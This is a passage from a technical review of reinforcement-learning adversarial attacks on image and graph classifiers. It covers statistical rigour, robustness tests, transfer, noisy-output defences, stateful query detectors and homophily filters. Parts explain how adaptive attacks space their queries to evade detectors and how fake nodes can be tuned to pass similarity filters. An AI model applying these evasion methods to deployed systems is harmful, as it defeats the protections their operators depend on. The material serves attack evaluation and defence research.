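Domico and colleagues plot their training curves with 95% intervals from three seeds, but their final comparison with Square Attack has no intervals. A made-up spread shows how much this matters. Suppose the three agents attacking ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had succeeded on 56%, 59% and 62% of images. The mean is 59%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and the usual interval for three values is

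$$59 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt 3} \approx 59 \pm 7.5.$$

Square Attack's 53% lies inside that interval, so the agents' lead could be due to chance. If the spread were the same against VGG-16 on SVHN, where the agents lead by 60% to 48%, Square Attack's result would lie outside the interval. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about ±2.1 points. The multiplier of 4.30 is so large because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give ±3.4 points, which is much too narrow.

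Resampling the results of the three runs doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting interval cannot extend beyond the best and worst run. A quarter of the time, all three runs fall on the same side of the true median, so the interval misses it. Three runs can also miss rare failures. If one training run in five collapses, there is a 51% chance that none of the three does.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend combining tasks by resampling the runs within each one to get an interval for performance over all of them. Domico and colleagues have six pairs of dataset and victim model, so three runs on each pair would make 18. Those 18 runs could support a claim about the average lead over Square Attack much better than a claim about any single pair. Their finding that training improves RL Max Loss is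 already better supported than the comparison with Square Attack, because RL Max Loss's success rate rose against every victim on both datasets.

An attacker may reasonably train three agents and keep the best. If results across training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three is on average about 2.5 points above the mean. Anyone reporting the best agent's result should select that agent on images separate from those used for the final evaluation, and count the queries from all three training runs.

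### When a learned attack fails

RL Max Loss succeeded on 28% of CIFAR-10 images against the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The model may resist most changes of that size, the agent may have trained badly, or changing five values at a time may work poorly on this architecture. Square Attack's 31% doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the highest achievable success rate could be close to 31% or far above it.

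RL Min Norm's 17% success rate on the same model is easier to interpret. This agent has no fixed distortion limit, and enough distortion will make any classifier wrong, so a low success rate can't mean that the model is robust. The perturbations in its successful attacks had an average length of 0.12, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. Its distortion penalty, its acceptance rule or the limit on steps must have stopped it from adding more distortion.

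Researchers can check whether an attack works by running it on a model with a known weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, slightly modify a network so that every input has an adversarial example within the budget. If an attack can't find these examples, its failure against the original network is not good evidence of robustness. They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. If the attack is a pretrained policy, the researcher should train a new agent on the modified network with the same settings, because the old agent might fail only because it was trained on a different network.

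Graph attacks also allow the opposite test. A model that classifies each node only by its own features, without message passing, can't be affected by fake neighbours. If an evasion attack that injects nodes appears to fool such a model, the experiment contains a mistake.

Raising the attack's budget is easier. Domico and colleagues trained RL Max Loss with distortion limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and its success rate rose steeply with the limit. At a limit of zero, the success rate equals the victim's ordinary error rate, so a few of the reported successes need no attack. At very large limits it should approach 100%, and if it levels off early, the attack probably has a problem. Chen and colleagues let their graph agent, G²-SNIA, add more words to the fake paper than it could in training, and the victim's confidence in the desired label kept rising without any retraining.

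### A white-box ceiling, and the worst case

A white-box attack with the same search space gives an idea of how high a success rate is possible. Against the GCNII model on Cora, G²-SNIA succeeded on only 54.8% of its targets, the same rate as a greedy attack that used the victim's own gradient. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain the low figure. Both attacks were limited to one fake node, one edge and the same number of words, so a less restricted attack might do much better.

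A white-box attack sets a reliable ceiling for attacks with less access only if it is itself strong. Against a TAGCN model on the DBLP citation graph, the white-box attack AFGSM succeeded 53.5% of the time and a greedy white-box attack 68.1%. G²-SNIA reached 70.0% with less access than either. The gap can be wider when an attack changes only a small number of an image's pixels. Croce and colleagues changed up to 150 pixels of an ImageNet picture to make a VGG network output a chosen class. Black-box random search succeeded on 98.2% of images, and the better of two white-box attacks succeeded on 62.8%.

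The safest estimate of a model's weakness therefore combines several attacks. Let $z_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ fools the model on input $i$, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case success rate over $n$ inputs is

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a z_{i,a}.$$

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks, including Square Attack, and counted an input as safe only if all four failed on it. They tested more than 50 published models, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported.

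For RL Max Loss and Square Attack on the vision transformer, the combined rate could be from 31% to 59%, depending on how many images both attacks solve, which Domico and colleagues don't report. A combined rate near 59% would make the agent useful to someone testing the model, even though Square Attack does better on average. But the worst case is the wrong measure for deciding which attack is better, because it ignores the queries the other attacks used.

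A weak attack can make a model look robust for years. Croce and colleagues retested two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, whose designers had used black-box attacks because computing gradients required too much computation. An earlier attack that changed up to 12 pixels had raised the error rates to 31% and 23%. On 100 test images, random search with the same pixel limit raised them to 55% and 51%.

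Defences need to be tested with attacks designed around how they work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences, although most of the original papers had tried to include such attacks. Nasr and colleagues did much the same for language-model defences in 2025. Training an agent against the defended model adapts the attack to the defence, but only within the actions and rewards its designer chose. If the defence removes isolated pixel changes, an agent that can make only isolated changes will fail however long it trains, so the designer has to give it other actions.

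### New images, new architectures and retrained victims

Transfer can mean that an adversarial image made for one model also fools another, or that a policy trained on one model produces good attacks on another. Unlike a finished image, a policy can adjust to the new model's outputs.

The easiest test of a policy uses new images from the same source. Domico and colleagues' agents passed it. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested G²-SNIA on the nodes it had trained on. They also ended training when their evaluation results stopped improving. If those evaluations used the same nodes, the final figures would be slightly too high.

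Attacking a new architecture is a harder test for a trained agent. Domico et al. and Chen et al. trained a separate agent for each victim model. Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA on four graph models, but they don't describe using an agent trained on one model to attack another. These results show that the training methods work on several victims, but not that a trained agent can attack a victim it wasn't trained on.

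Domico and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing policy to a new victim model would work better than training one from scratch, but they leave the experiment to future work. A first version would need no more training, since they already have agents for three victims. Running each agent on the two models it didn't train on, and comparing it with an untrained agent, would show how much of the learning carries over. Testing the hypothesis itself would require comparing how many queries an adapted agent and a new one need to reach the same success rate.

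Results from related attacks are mixed. Kozák and colleagues' malware agent beat random choice on the detector it had trained on but did worse than random on antivirus products. PatchHunter's patterns often worked on depth-estimation models that were not used in the search. Croce and colleagues made universal patches with white-box attacks on a ResNet, then applied them to a VGG network. The success rates were 3.3% and 1.3%, compared with 70.8% for Patch-RS, which could query the VGG network.

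The similarity of the two models' training data also matters. Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate and the victims the same training, validation and test nodes, which they say departs from a normal black-box setting. Gradient attacks that relied on the surrogate would probably have done worse without this shared data.

The third test retrains the victim with the same architecture but a new seed or newer data, as the owner of a commercial service would do from time to time. Domico and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Lan and Yuan don't report such a test. It would also help explain what an image policy has learned, because a preference for pixels near the centre should survive retraining, while habits that exploit one network's peculiar errors probably wouldn't.

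### Victims that randomise their answers

A model's owner can add randomness to the outputs so that an attacker learns less from each query. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) tested this defence against an agent that trains with PPO. The agent attacked three networks that sort photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. At each step, it sets one pixel of a 32 × 32 image to one of eight intensities, which gives 8,192 possible actions. It may change up to 32 pixels. It loses 1 point for each change, gains 10 for fooling the model, and loses 10 if it runs out of changes.

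The agents trained under four conditions, which differed in what the model returned: only its predicted label, its full list of probabilities, only the probability of the correct class, or a partly random list. The partly random list was the defence. It kept the correct class's true probability and divided the rest at random among the other classes. If the model was 90% sure of a stop sign, the agent saw 0.90 for "stop" and a new random split of the remaining 0.10 after every query.

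By the end of training, success rates in the four conditions differed by only one or two percentage points for each network. The agents had succeeded in about 74% of episodes against ResNet18, 73% against MobileNetV2 and 83% against DenseNet121. Agents that saw more accurate information did better at first, so the defence may have delayed the attack.

The claim in the title, that noise can help the attacker, rests on results for individual classes. The noisy condition gave the highest success rate, by at least one point, in four classes for MobileNetV2, two for ResNet18 and one for DenseNet121. For class 39 on MobileNetV2, its success rate was at least 16 points higher than that of any other condition. Bakos and colleagues propose that the noise created a kind of adversarial training that strengthened the agent.

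The number of classes is weak evidence for this. At least 52 of the 129 combinations of class and network had a clear winner. If the four conditions were equally good for the attacker, the noisy one would come first in about 13 of those by chance, but it came first in seven. The large gap in class 39 needs an explanation, but it could be the luck of one training run. Bakos and colleagues used a fixed seed of 42 and don't report repeat runs. Their four parallel environments had different seeds but supplied data to the same agent.

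The success rate also covers all of training, so an agent that found an effective attack for class 39 early would keep an advantage even if the others caught up later. Repeating the experiment with ten seeds and testing the finished agents on new images would address both problems.

The defence was mild, since it never changed the label or the correct class's probability. The agent's rewards depended only on the label. The defence would also have little effect on RL Max Loss, whose reward and acceptance rule use only the correct class's probability.

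Noise on that probability would be more of an obstacle. Suppose each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a pixel change lowers the true probability by 0.01. An attacker who takes one reading before the change and one after will wrongly conclude 36% of the time that the probability rose. Averaging about 22 readings of each image reduces this to 5%, so an attacker can overcome the noise by making many more queries.

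Randomness can also create false successes. If a model gives a random wrong label on 1% of queries, an attack that stops at the first wrong label has a 95% chance of recording a success within 300 queries, even if its perturbations do nothing. Researchers should resubmit the final image many times and report how often the model mislabels it.

### Looking for similar queries

Another defence uses the fact that an attack sends many versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, keep a record of past queries and convert each into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For a new query $q$, the detector computes the average distance to its $k$ nearest predecessors $q_1,\dots,q_k$,

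$$D(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\|e(q)-e(q_j)\big\|_2,$$

where $e$ is the conversion, and raises an alarm if $D(q)$ is too small.

A detector that compares queries would easily catch RL Max Loss, because its perturbations are at most 0.3 long and it sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures in a row. Sending queries slowly helps if the detector deletes old records, and using several accounts could help if it checks each account separately, but neither helps against a long record shared across accounts. The pretrained version of DBAR sends no trial queries after training, so the detector would have nothing to compare.

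Adaptive attacks have weakened the defence considerably. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses some queries to estimate how close two queries must be for the detector to classify them as similar, then spaces later queries just far enough apart to avoid this. Against recent detectors, the method raised the success rates of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

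Those attacks were designed by hand, but an agent could learn the same behaviour if each alarm lowered its reward and it could make larger changes at each step, since five small pixel changes may not be enough. Unless the attacker had a copy of the detector to train against, the agent would set off many alarms before it learned to avoid them.

### Fake neighbours that look out of place

Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, gives a defender something to check. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measure it for a node $u$ as

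$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}X_j\Big),$$

the similarity between the node's own features $X_u$ and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. They found that node injection does great damage to homophily, because the attacker is free to choose features that are very unlike the target's. A defence that looks for dissimilar neighbours can then weaken the attack or stop it altogether.

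The simplest such defence deletes links between papers that share too few words. Suppose a target paper has 20 words and a real neighbour has 18, with five in common. They then share 5 of the 33 different words in the two papers, or 15%. A fake paper with 54 words, two of them in common with the target, shares 2 of 72, or 3%. A threshold of 5% would delete the fake link and keep the real one. It would also delete some unusual but genuine citations, so the defender has to check how much the filter lowers accuracy on a clean graph.

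This is a particular problem for G²-SNIA, and for TIRBA as Lan and Yuan tested it, because the fake node in each attack has only one link, to the target. If the filter deletes that link, the attack has no effect.

TIRBA computes a quantity that a defender could use. Its critic subtracts the average representation of the target's original neighbours from the target's own, and Lan and Yuan explain that this difference captures the homophily broken by the fake edge. TIRBA's hint about the second most likely class also tends to make the fake paper look like one on another subject.

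G²A2C penalises fake nodes whose features differ too much from those of real nodes, but not fake nodes that are unlike the nodes they connect to. For example, a fake paper can look like a normal paper on neural networks and still be an odd neighbour for a paper on theory.

### Do node and edge budgets measure what a defender would notice?

Adding one node and one edge is a tiny change to a graph of 2,708 papers, but it may be a large change for the target paper. If the target had only one neighbour before the attack, the fake link makes up half of its links. A budget stated as a share of the target's neighbourhood would describe this better than a count for the whole graph.

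Word limits have a similar weakness, because a fake paper can stay within the limit while combining words that no real paper combines. Every fake paper from G²-SNIA is as long as the longest real one. Chen and colleagues also dropped the original AFGSM attack's rule restricting which words could appear together, to make this baseline as strong as possible.

TIRBA's feature budget is looser in training than in its definition. Lan and Yuan define it as a limit on the number of features above zero, but in training they penalise the sum of the feature values, and the function that produces those values never outputs exactly zero. On Cora, a fake paper could have all 1,433 words at a value of 0.01 each, so every word would count towards the defined limit even though the sum would be only about 14.

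Even a defender who inspected the altered graph might not call the model's new answer a mistake, because changing the graph can change the correct answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied graphs in which the correct label depends partly on a node's links. They found that, for most nodes, common attack budgets allow many changes that alter the correct label. This is most likely for nodes with few links. They studied changes to edges, but adding a new neighbour can raise the same question.

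An attacker can also make homophily part of the objective. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* does this by subtracting a penalty for the damage to homophily:

$$\max_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(G') - \lambda\, C(G,G'),$$

where $C$ measures how far the altered graph $G'$ departs from the homophily of the original graph $G$. The penalty can't improve the best possible attack on an undefended model, since it only discourages some options. Against defences that look for dissimilar neighbours, it made the attacks much stronger. In the example with the filter, the attacker would copy some of the target's words into the fake paper, leaving less room for misleading ones. An agent could learn this trade-off if its reward included the same penalty.

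A filter that stops current learned attacks may fail against an agent trained with the filter in place. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested seven popular graph defences with attacks designed for each one, and found that most were little or no better than an undefended model. Those attacks changed edges and did not add nodes. Chen and colleagues left testing G²-SNIA on robust graph models to future work, and Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA only on four standard models.
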